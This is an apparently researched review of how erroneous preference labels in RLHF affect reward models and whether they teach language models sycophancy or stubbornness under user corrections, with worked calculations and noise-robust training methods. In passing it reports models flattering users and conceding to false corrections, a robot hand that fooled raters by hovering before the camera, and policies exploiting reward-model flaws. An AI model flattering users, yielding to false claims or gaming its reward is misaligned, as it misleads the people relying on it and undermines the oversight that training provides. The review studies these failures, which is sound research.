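Language models also make errors when they replace people as labelers, though the errors are different. Wu gave fifteen models, among them GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and asked each to pick a reply and give reasons. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected. The model's original answer was still in the conversation for it to check. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. When Wu let the models choose without giving reasons, four of them became much easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

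In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly, then called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering. Half of the thirteen models with usable data gave in more than 91% of the time. Giving in was not always a mistake, since nobody had established which reply in each pair was better. Still, models that reliably noticed when their choice was misdescribed dropped the same choice when the experimenter disagreed.

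A model judge that labels a correction exchange reads the user's objection to the first answer, even though nobody argues with the judge itself during ordinary labelling. If that objection sways the judge as the experimenter's did, the judge's wrong labels will favour answers that yield to the user. Wu didn't test whether this happens.

Measuring error directly requires pairs in which one reply is known to be faulty. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, built such pairs by having another model plant errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard prompts, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic. Some errors reversed cause and effect, and others removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user. A model judge comparing original answers with their corrupted copies picked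 the original in at least 96% of cases for every type of error.

The judge did far worse when the two replies differed in more than correctness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash revise each corrupted answer twice, once with feedback that identified the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error. Gemini-3.1-Pro, as judge, preferred that revision in 54.6% of these cases, and in the rest it preferred the revision that was still wrong or declared a tie. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers conclude that the judge favored these changes. The replies in a correction exchange usually differ in style as well as correctness, so 54.6% is probably a better estimate of the judge's accuracy on them than 96%.

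It would still be too pessimistic as an estimate for ordinary labels, because the 205 cases are, by construction, the ones that a strong model couldn't repair unaided, about a tenth of the total. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B did the revising, the same judge preferred the repaired answer 80.9% of the time, because many errors that Qwen3-8B couldn't fix were easy for Gemini-3.1-Pro to see. Gemini-3-Flash showed the same pattern when it judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, preferring the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help and in 72.2% where it had needed the feedback. A model's mistakes as a judge therefore tend to fall on the questions it can't answer itself. If the policy and the judge are similar models, wrong labels will be concentrated on the questions where the policy is also wrong.

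Labels can be wrong even if no judge has made a mistake. The replies in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, were rated by GPT-4 rather than by people. Wu recounts that a bug affected the scores and that developers discovered it only months after the release, when they inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples. Some of those pairs may have been near ties, which a small correction can reverse, so the share of seriously wrong labels could be lower.

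### What the judge brings to the task

A judge who can't check an answer may rely on their opinion of the model instead. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) examined how such opinions affect labels, using videos of a simulated self-driving car rather than a language model. They start with a choice between two roads, one short but close to a cliff, the other long but safe. A skilled driver should take the short road, while a clumsy one should take the long road. So a judge labelling routes for a car to learn from needs some belief about how well the car will drive.

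Before labelling, some participants watched the car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Participants who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than those who had seen the safe drive, but the effect was small. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the original 259 participants, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident.

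If the same thing happens with language models, a judge who respects the model would favour responses that hold their position. Suppose the judge can't tell whether the model's first answer is right but knows that its answers usually are. With the worked example's share of false corrections, this judge could side with the model every time and be right more often than not, but would mislabel every exchange in which the correction was valid. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, which might help. But nobody in their study labelled exchanges in which a user corrects a model, so applying the study to stubbornness is an inference.

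*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that people who label under sustained strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material, come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in this state, and the state shifts their preference by $\delta$, the overall preference shifts by $f\delta$. In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points, which turns an even split into 53 to 47. By the formula for the best policy, that shift would raise the share of comforting replies from 50% to 56% when $k$ is 0.5, and to 77% when $k$ is 0.1.

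Hiring more raters under the same conditions might not make the shift much easier to measure. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each team, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

No one has yet observed this shift in preference data. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, and little is known about strain in people who compare chatbot replies. The paper makes five predictions and proposes how to test them. The most direct is that raters prefer validating replies more as their exposure grows, but only the companies that hold rater-level records can check this. Outsiders can test whether public models validate users most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral ones. The hypothesis would be weakened if preferences stayed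 stable over time after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the hypothesis is right, the resulting label errors would favour reassuring replies, which more often give in than hold their position when a user disputes an answer.

### Firm tone against agreement

Judge errors that favour confident replies are the ones that would most plausibly produce stubbornness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence of such errors. The researchers instructed several language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowd-workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. The crowd-workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without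 any instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones.

Other crowd-workers rated the answers for quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. The correlation alone doesn't establish that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also be more assertive. In a separate test, refusing to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. Hosking and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality.

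Those models are now several generations old, but newer tests suggest the same thing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a major public ranking. The models scored answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, which were either stated plainly or preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, every reward model preferred the plain one, although a hedged error is less misleading. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Reward models learn from labels, so this is indirect evidence that the labels favour directness.

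Tone also affects model judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive wording in one of the two candidate answers shifted the judges' verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under the standard prompt. With another prompting method, the shift was at most 2 points.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral situation, often with a planted flaw, in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, but it had almost no effect on how far readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. A confident tone may therefore stop judges from looking for mistakes without making the conclusion more attractive. In a correction exchange, that could be enough to make a judge miss the mistake. However, the participants were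 not labelling preferences, and there is no answer key to check moral verdicts against.

Sharma and colleagues found that judges also tend to favour replies that agree with the user. When a user corrects the model, this tendency favours conceding over holding firm. It seems to be stronger in model judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they favoured sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The same judges favoured vague replies more than people did, which is hard to explain if they simply prefer firmness.

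A small calculation with invented numbers shows what happens when the two pulls compete. Let $t$ measure how clearly the judge can see which reply is true, and let $n$ be the pull of a firm tone minus the pull of agreement. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the judge's log-odds of preferring the reply that holds are $n + t$ if the first answer was right and $n - t$ if it was wrong. The shares of wrong labels are then:

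| | False corrections | Valid corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check ($t = 2$), firm tone pulls harder ($n = 0.3$) | 9% | 15% |
| Hard to check ($t = 0.2$), firm tone pulls harder ($n = 0.3$) | 38% | 52% |
| Easy to check ($t = 2$), agreement pulls harder ($n = -0.3$) | 15% | 9% |
| Hard to check ($t = 0.2$), agreement pulls harder ($n = -0.3$) | 52% | 38% |

The same modest bias adds few label errors when the truth is plain, but when it isn't, the bias pushes the error rate for one kind of exchange past 50%. The sign of $n$ determines which kind. Labels on hard questions teach stubbornness if the bias toward a firm tone is stronger, and sycophancy if the bias toward agreement is stronger. The sign may differ between human and model judges, and from one subject area to another. None of these studies measured both biases on the same correction exchanges, so the direction of the overall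 error in such data is unknown.

Whether a reply holds the model's original position is also separate from how firm it sounds. "You're right, it fell in 1991" concedes without hedging, while "I still believe it was 1989, though I may be mistaken" holds the position but expresses doubt. A preference for firm replies therefore favours holding only if the replies that hold are usually the firmer ones.

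### How often is the user right?

The worked example also assumed that 60% of users' objections were false. That figure is even harder to replace with a measurement than the judges' error rate.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find places in public chat logs where users criticised a reply, then had a second model decide whether each criticism should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The second model accepted 47.9% of the criticisms, and human annotators confirmed 86.1% of a sample of its decisions. This filter only separated general complaints from personal ones, so the 47.9% doesn't measure how often users were right. It could accept a criticism from a user who confidently supplies a wrong date, and it would reject one from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, even though that user made no mistake.

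The researchers also measured how much criticism helps a model revise its answer. On the real conversations, Gemini-3-Flash dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases when given the complaint and in 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. A complaint counted as dealt with if the new reply did what the user wanted, so a model that adopted a user's false correction would score well.

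The results for planted errors are easier to interpret because every objection was valid. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, without saying where, raised Gemini-3-Flash's repair rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 49.2% to 59.5%. So a justified objection can help a model even when it gives no details. Sharma and colleagues had tested similar objections regardless of whether the answer was right, and those reduced accuracy.

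Other studies of real use count objections or give examples of them. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched the logs of real sessions for phrases such as "wrong", "doesn't work", "try again" and "fix". This search would also match a request to fix a typo in the user's own essay, and it doesn't test whether a complaint was justified. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a student who questioned a mean of 11 and proposed 12.167, and another who pointed out that the number 6 belonged to both of the sets in a counting problem. Both students were right, and ChatGPT conceded both times. Two examples aren't enough to estimate a rate, and students who are sure enough to object to a sum may be more reliable than people who object to a historical date. *ChatBench* (2025) measured how often people answered a question correctly although the model's last answer was wrong, which shows whether users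 can resist a model's mistakes but leaves out their objections to right answers.

None of these studies reports what share of users' corrections are valid. To measure it, researchers would have to collect corrections on questions with known answers and check both the model's first answer and the user's objection. The result would apply only to the model and users studied. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the share of objections that are false is $9/(9+m)$, where $m$ is how many times more often users object to a wrong answer than to a right one. The worked example set $m$ at 6. If $m$ were 3, 75% of objections would be false. If it were 12, only 43% would be false, and holding every time would no longer be the better rule.

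## How much label error does it take to spoil a reward model, and can it be repaired?

To test how wrong labels affect a reward model, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on the altered data, then tested both on 8,552 further pairs with their original labels.

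The swaps quickly shrank the average score gap between the chosen and rejected replies. By Wu's estimate, DeBERTa's gap halves when 16.3% of the labels are swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred reply gets the higher score, held up much better. These are the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
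|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If a reply wins a share $p$ of the clean labels and a share $s$ of all labels is swapped at random, the reply now wins

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

The ranking stays the same as long as $s$ is below one half, but the gap between the scores shrinks as $s$ rises. A reply that won 95% of the clean labels leads by 2.9 points. With 16.3% of the labels swapped, it wins 80% of them and leads by 1.4. When two replies are nearly tied, swapping 25% of the labels halves the gap. Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula allows for any pair, perhaps because a single pass through the data doesn't bring the scores to their ideal values.

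Halving every reward gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty $k$ for leaving the starting model. In the worked example, the policy would end up holding its position 70% of the time instead of 84%. A developer who knew about the shrinkage could offset it by halving $k$.

In practice the swaps also changed the order of some replies, as the last column shows. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, because some made a pair's ranking agree with its test label and others made it disagree. Random errors didn't teach DeBERTa to reverse the correct rankings. As the swaps increased, the share of test pairs that it ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

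Even the reward model trained with half its labels swapped at random, which leaves them with no information, tended to score longer replies higher (rank correlation 0.39). Random errors can therefore still bias a reward model if they leave it relying on surface features such as length. If replies that defend an answer are usually longer than replies that concede, this bias would favour defending the answer.

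The halving points also leave out the errors already in HH-RLHF. If 10–15% of the original labels were wrong, as Wu assumes, the gap halves at a total error rate of 23–26% for DeBERTa and 36–38% for Gemma. Wu suggests that the much larger reward models in commercial use may tolerate more error, but did not test any.

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether corruption in a reward model leads to worse replies. Another model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model selected the reply it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored that selection. When a clean model made the selection, the chosen replies scored 0.335 points higher than a random reply. This gain shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the loss came from changes in that order, not from smaller gaps between scores.

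Meanwhile, the scores that each corrupted model gave its chosen replies kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Any scorer would show this, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 8, but a developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like steady improvement. The test measures quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so it can't detect errors in those labels. Wu also did not use reinforcement learning to train a policy, which could exploit a faulty reward model more than selection does.

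### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by their score gap. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random.

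Part of the reason is that some pairs affect training more than others. A pair's weight in training is $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, the slope of the training penalty, where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.02 when the chosen reply already leads by 4 points. So once the reward model has learned the obvious distinctions, most of what it still has to learn comes from close pairs.

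This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on a clear pair pulls with a strength of 0.98, harder than any label on a close pair. The clear distinctions probably survive because milder pairs with correct labels teach them too. A refusal to give out a stranger's home address is a clear case of caution, and many other pairs reward caution. Finer distinctions may appear only in the close pairs. A result from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) is consistent with this. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, they sorted HH-RLHF by clarity and trained a reward model on each tenth. The model trained on the clearest tenth was not the best. Its training penalty fell quickly to zero, and it learned surface patterns.

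Errors on clear pairs can do severe damage in other settings. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots on preference labels, flipping the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. A running robot still earned 84% of what it earned with the true reward when they flipped an eighth of the labels, but only 9% when they flipped a quarter. The most harmful kind of error seems to depend on the task and on how much the rest of the data can correct. Wu's result is more worrying for correction exchanges, because judges make most of their mistakes on hard questions.

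### Do wrong labels matter at all?

Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues showed that a network could learn to recognise handwritten digits even if each correct label came with twenty random ones. With the random labels spread over ten digits, about three of every 21 labels are for the right digit and two are for each wrong digit. The right digit is therefore still the most common label, although 86% of the labels are wrong. By analogy, mistakes by human judges might make a language model only slightly worse.

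Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that more data won't fix the regular, predictable errors human raters make. A model that predicts their ratings perfectly must also predict those errors, so more data only makes it better at predicting what people will approve of, including what they approve of by mistake.

The digit example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose labellers misread sevens as ones and give each seven two wrong labels for every right one. Only 67% of these labels are wrong, a smaller share than in the random case, but the network will learn to call a seven a one because all the wrong labels are "one". Preference training tolerates less error than digit training even when the errors are random. A judge chooses between only two replies, so wrong labels can't be spread over nine alternatives, and the tolerance ends once half the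 labels are wrong.

Optimists also argue that training, as done in practice, limits how far a language model can follow a rater's mistakes. The model starts with knowledge from an enormous amount of text, developers train it on ratings for a limited time, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model. OpenAI researchers tested this penalty in 2020 on a model that wrote summaries. As they weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries more and then less, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The result gives both sides some support, since light training improved the summaries but heavy training led the model to exploit the reward model's flaws.

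Pessimists point to a simulated robot hand, trained on human ratings in 2017, that learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it appear to grasp the ball. Pessimists also argue that a model trained on human writing should find human errors especially easy to predict. Optimists reply that the robot learned from scratch, without the knowledge a language model starts with. Both sides expect models to become somewhat sycophantic because raters like to hear their own views, but they disagree about whether the damage will stay that mild as models become more capable.

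Whether a language model learns to be stubborn depends on what its reward model learns from judges who are right about most things and wrong about a few. The rule "prefer the true answer" would fit nearly all of their labels. A reward model that had learned it might treat the labels on a popular misconception as noise and still score the true answer higher. But the rule "prefer the answer that educated people believe" would fit the labels on the misconception too, and a reward model that had learned that rule would reproduce the misconception.

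### Reward models that reject some of their labels

Reward models disagree with many of the labels they train on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two public reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had trained on three other datasets, but only one had also trained on HH-RLHF. The extra training raised agreement with HH-RLHF's human labels from 57% to 74%. On the remaining 26% of pairs, the model still scored the rejected reply higher, even though it had trained on those labels. On 8% of all pairs, the model that hadn't trained on HH-RLHF agreed with the label and the model that had did not.

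The researchers also had GPT-4 judge which replies were helpful and harmless. It found no difference in 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the label, but on only 34% of those where neither did. GPT-4 and the reward models thus tended to disagree with the same labels. Some of these labels were probably wrong, since the reward model was more likely to disagree with a label if the rejected reply was harmless or eloquent, or if the chosen one was sexually explicit.

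However, a reward model's disagreement with a label is not a reliable sign that the label is wrong. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a sample of the pairs in a different style, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch from agreeing to disagreeing with a label rose by 12–13% when the rewriting made the chosen reply less positive in tone or the rejected reply more positive. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4 and the reward model agree because they learned similar ideas of helpfulness from the text they first trained on.

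If so, a reward model is least likely to reject labels that reflect a popular misconception, because much of that text contains the misconception too. It may even reject an expert's correct label. It can much more easily reject careless labels, which fit neither the text nor the other labels.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Several methods try to repair training on faulty labels. We can see how they would handle a shared misconception by considering 100 labels on exchanges in which the model gave a popular wrong answer and the user validly corrected it. As in the earlier example, 85 labels wrongly favour holding and 15 correctly favour yielding, while the error rate over all correction exchanges is 22%.

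The simplest repair is the robust DPO mentioned earlier, which assumes that every label flips at the same known rate $\epsilon$. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) gives the details. Write $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO penalty when the label prefers $y_w$, and $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ for what the penalty would have been with the opposite label. The corrected penalty is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

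Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 20% and the policy favours the better reply by 2 points. The correction changes the ordinary penalties, 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a wrong one, to −0.54 and 2.79. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is

$$0.8 \times (-0.54) + 0.2 \times 2.79 = 0.13$$

which is what the policy would have paid if every label had been correct. The errors cancel out on average, and with $\epsilon$ at zero the formula turns back into ordinary DPO. The price is that individual labels have a larger effect, so the method needs more data as $\epsilon$ approaches one half.

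On the 100 misconception labels, the correction makes things worse. A developer who sets $\epsilon$ to the overall rate of 22% is assuming that errors alone would produce at least 22 labels for yielding, but there are only 15. The true preference for holding that the formula implies is then

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.22}{1 - 2 \times 0.22} = 1.125$$

or more than 100%. No finite score gap fits this, so a policy that can recognise the misconception gets pushed towards holding without limit. Ordinary DPO would at least have stopped at the gap that corresponds to 85%.

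### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Bukharin and colleagues make a different assumption, that most labels are right and a few are wrong in arbitrary ways. Their method, R3M, gives each pair $i$ its own correction term $\delta_i$ and adds it to the score gap:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } y_w) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A large $\delta_i$ lets the reward model explain a label as an error without changing its scores. To stop it from explaining every label this way, training charges a price of $\lambda|\delta_i|$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The best value at each step is

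$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - \text{gap},\; 0\}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the correction begins when the reward model scores the chosen reply more than 0.4 points below the rejected one. At 3 points below, $\delta_i$ is 2.6 and the label pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.95. The method caps the pull of any label at $\lambda$, so labels that contradict what the reward model has learned have less influence.

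Bukharin and colleagues prove that if wrong labels are rare enough, this recovers the true rewards about as accurately as clean data would. Their proof covers a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and replies. Their error bound contains the term $4s/n$, where $s$ is the number of wrong labels and $n$ is the total number of labels. If wrong labels remain a fixed share of the data, collecting more data doesn't shrink this term.

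In tests with three simulated robots, R3M beat ordinary training in nearly every condition, including one where the simulated judge gave too much weight to the end of each clip. It also helped when the researchers flipped the clearest quarter of the labels, but the running robot still earned only 21% of what it earned with the true reward, compared with 9% under ordinary training.

The researchers then used R3M to train Llama 2 on ordinary human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training. On dialogue from HH-RLHF, the model trained with R3M won 64.1% of comparisons, and the model trained with ordinary DPO won 59.9%. On summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts for each task, these differences are suggestive but not conclusive. R3M treated only 1.2% of the dialogue labels as outliers, far below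 most estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF. It may miss most wrong labels, or many of the disagreements that those estimates count as errors may not be errors.

With the misconception, R3M discounts the correct labels because they are in the minority. The 85 wrong labels agree with each other, so the reward model learns to score holding 1.7 points higher, and the wrong labels fit its scores. The 15 correct labels, from the judges who knew the answer, contradict those scores, and with $\lambda$ at 0.6 their pull falls from 0.85 to 0.6.

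### Modelling which labels get flipped

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), a method from 2025, drops the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It treats labelling as two stages. The judge first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and then outside factors may flip the recorded label, with a probability $\epsilon_i$ that depends on the pair. The probability of the recorded label is therefore

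$$(1-\epsilon_i)\,\sigma(\text{gap}_i) + \epsilon_i\,\big(1 - \sigma(\text{gap}_i)\big)$$

The method estimates $\epsilon_i$ from features of the pair related to a judge's likely uncertainty, and training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the policy. For example, if judges are careless with long replies, a length feature could capture this, and labels on long replies would then count for less.

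In principle, this model could describe a shared misconception, since $\epsilon_i$ could be high on the questions the misconception affects. But a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether this has happened. If 85% of labels favour holding, it could be that 85% of true preferences do too and no labels were flipped, or that 90% of true preferences favour yielding and 94% of labels were flipped. To choose between the two, the developer needs information from outside the labels, such as an answer key for some of the questions. Labellers' uncertainty doesn't help either, because people who believe a misconception are often sure of it.

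### Flipping suspect labels

Developers can look for wrong labels and reverse them instead of adjusting the training penalty. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' scores for each reply. In about 25% of the pairs, the reply the judge had rejected had the higher average score. In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the judge had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

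To check whether negative gaps indicate errors, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human labels on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54% of pairs with gaps near zero, and only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the 20% of training pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved the models. The researchers also trained an assistant using reward models whose training data had the labels reversed on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. GPT-4 preferred this assistant to one trained by the ordinary procedure in most comparisons of harmlessness, but called most comparisons of helpfulness a tie.

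This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal. The results are compatible if Wu's smallest gaps were near ties, most of them correctly labeled, while Wang and colleagues' lowest gaps were strongly negative. Reversing labels can therefore greatly improve or greatly harm a reward model, depending on the cutoff the developer chooses.

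Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested the effect of relabelling on a policy. They trained a single reward model on the human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by DPO, once on the original labels and once on the reversed ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its replies with those of the model before DPO:

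| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Suspect labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance could explain the gain on summaries but not the gain on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But a language model judged the replies, and Revel and colleagues found that language models and reward models tend to go against the same human labels, so part of the gain may reflect a bias shared by the judge and the reward model.

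Relabelling depends on the correct labels setting a pattern that the wrong ones conflict with. In the misconception example, most of the labels are wrong, so the reward model learns to favour holding the wrong position. The 15 correct labels then look suspect, and reversing them leaves all 100 labels in favour of the wrong answer. Averaging ten reward models doesn't prevent this, because all ten learned from the same judges.

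The main method in Xu and colleagues' paper brings in outside information through human labels. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, a reward model learns from those labels, and people then relabel some of the pairs on which the two disagree. After several rounds, with people labelling 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, agreement with the reference labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The reference labels were the reversed ones from the table, so a reward model had already influenced the labels used to measure success. In a comparison run with no human labels, the reward model barely improved on GPT-4o's labels, with agreement rising only from 75.0% to 75.7% after five rounds.

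Even well-informed people might not correct a shared misconception under this method, because they would rarely see the relevant pairs. If GPT-4o has the misconception, it labels pairs on the subject consistently, and the reward model learns those labels easily. The method treats such pairs as reliable and has people check less than 0.1% of the data from that region. It instead sends people the pairs that the reward model has difficulty learning.

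## Does training a model to resist false corrections make it reject valid ones?

Training a model to resist false corrections can make it reject valid ones, even if every label is correct. If the data contain only false corrections, training rewards the model for holding its position every time. Two research groups have trained models to resist false corrections and then tested how they respond to valid ones. Their results are the most direct evidence on stubbornness, but their labels came from known answers, not from fallible judges. Any stubbornness they found was therefore not caused by judges' errors like those in the worked example.

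### Training on false corrections alone

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used a test with two turns. The model first answers a question without any feedback. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If the answer is wrong, the model receives a short note that supports the right one, either as a neutral reference note or as something the user thinks. The test gives two rates:

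$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{right answers dropped under pressure}}{\text{all right first answers}} \qquad R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after the note}}{\text{all wrong first answers}}$$

A good model has a low rate of accepting false corrections and a high rate of accepting valid ones. A model that never changes an answer scores zero on both, so a researcher who measured only the first rate would think it perfect.

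The questions came from four public datasets. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, PopQA covers little-known people and things, EX-FEVER contains claims to be judged true or false, and AQuA contains math word problems. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are small, openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before any further training, the two Llama models dropped more than 70% of their right answers under pressure, averaged over the four datasets. Gemma dropped 50% and Qwen3 only 17%. When given a reference note, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same text as a personal view, that share was 7 to 15 percentage points lower.

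Notes helped least on TruthfulQA, where the models corrected only 7–17% of their wrong answers. The notes were extracts from Wikipedia that didn't always settle the question. For example, one question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The note gives the areas of Nauru and Monaco, and the model has to work out that Monaco is too small. The low correction rate therefore doesn't prove that misconceptions are hard to correct with evidence.

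Ma and colleagues then trained each model by DPO on preference pairs built from its own earlier behaviour. One set of pairs rewarded the model for keeping right answers under pressure, another rewarded it for switching to the right answer after evidence, and a third combined the two. For Llama-3.1 on two of the datasets, the rates changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Yields to false corrections | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the user's note |
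|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | False corrections only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| PopQA | False corrections only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Evidence only | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training on false corrections alone made Llama-3.1 much less sycophantic but also much more likely to reject valid corrections. On the half of the questions set aside for training, the original model corrected 80% of its wrong verdicts after a reference note and 56% after a user's note. If the test half was similar, the trained model corrected only about 26% and 7%. The accuracy of its first answers also fell by 7 points. On PopQA, however, the same kind of training made the model better at both resisting pressure and using evidence.

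Ma and colleagues don't explain this contrast, but the question format may contribute to it. The answer to a PopQA question is usually a name or a short phrase, which the model can often copy from the note. EX-FEVER allows only two answers, so a model that changes its answer always switches to the opposite verdict. The original Llama-3.1 reversed 91% of its correct verdicts under pressure, and some of its corrections after a note may have come from the same tendency to switch whenever a second message arrived. If so, training would have removed that tendency along with some real use of evidence. The paper doesn't measure how often the model drops a correct verdict after a note that supports it, which would help test this explanation.

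Across the four models and four datasets, training on false corrections alone reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at updating on at least one of the two kinds of note. Ma and colleagues count any loss, however small, and three of the nine cases involve losses of 3 points or less. For Llama-3.1 on TruthfulQA, which has only 120 test questions, 3 points is about two questions. The other six cases involve larger losses and are harder to dismiss. On EX-FEVER, for example, Llama-3.2 corrected 18 points fewer of its wrong verdicts after a reference note. The trade-off also appeared when the models learned to imitate the preferred replies instead of training with DPO, in nine of the 13 cases where yielding fell.

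Training on evidence alone could instead make a model more likely to accept false corrections. On AQuA, it raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1 corrected after a reference note by 15 points, but it also raised the rate at which the model yielded to false corrections by 12 points.

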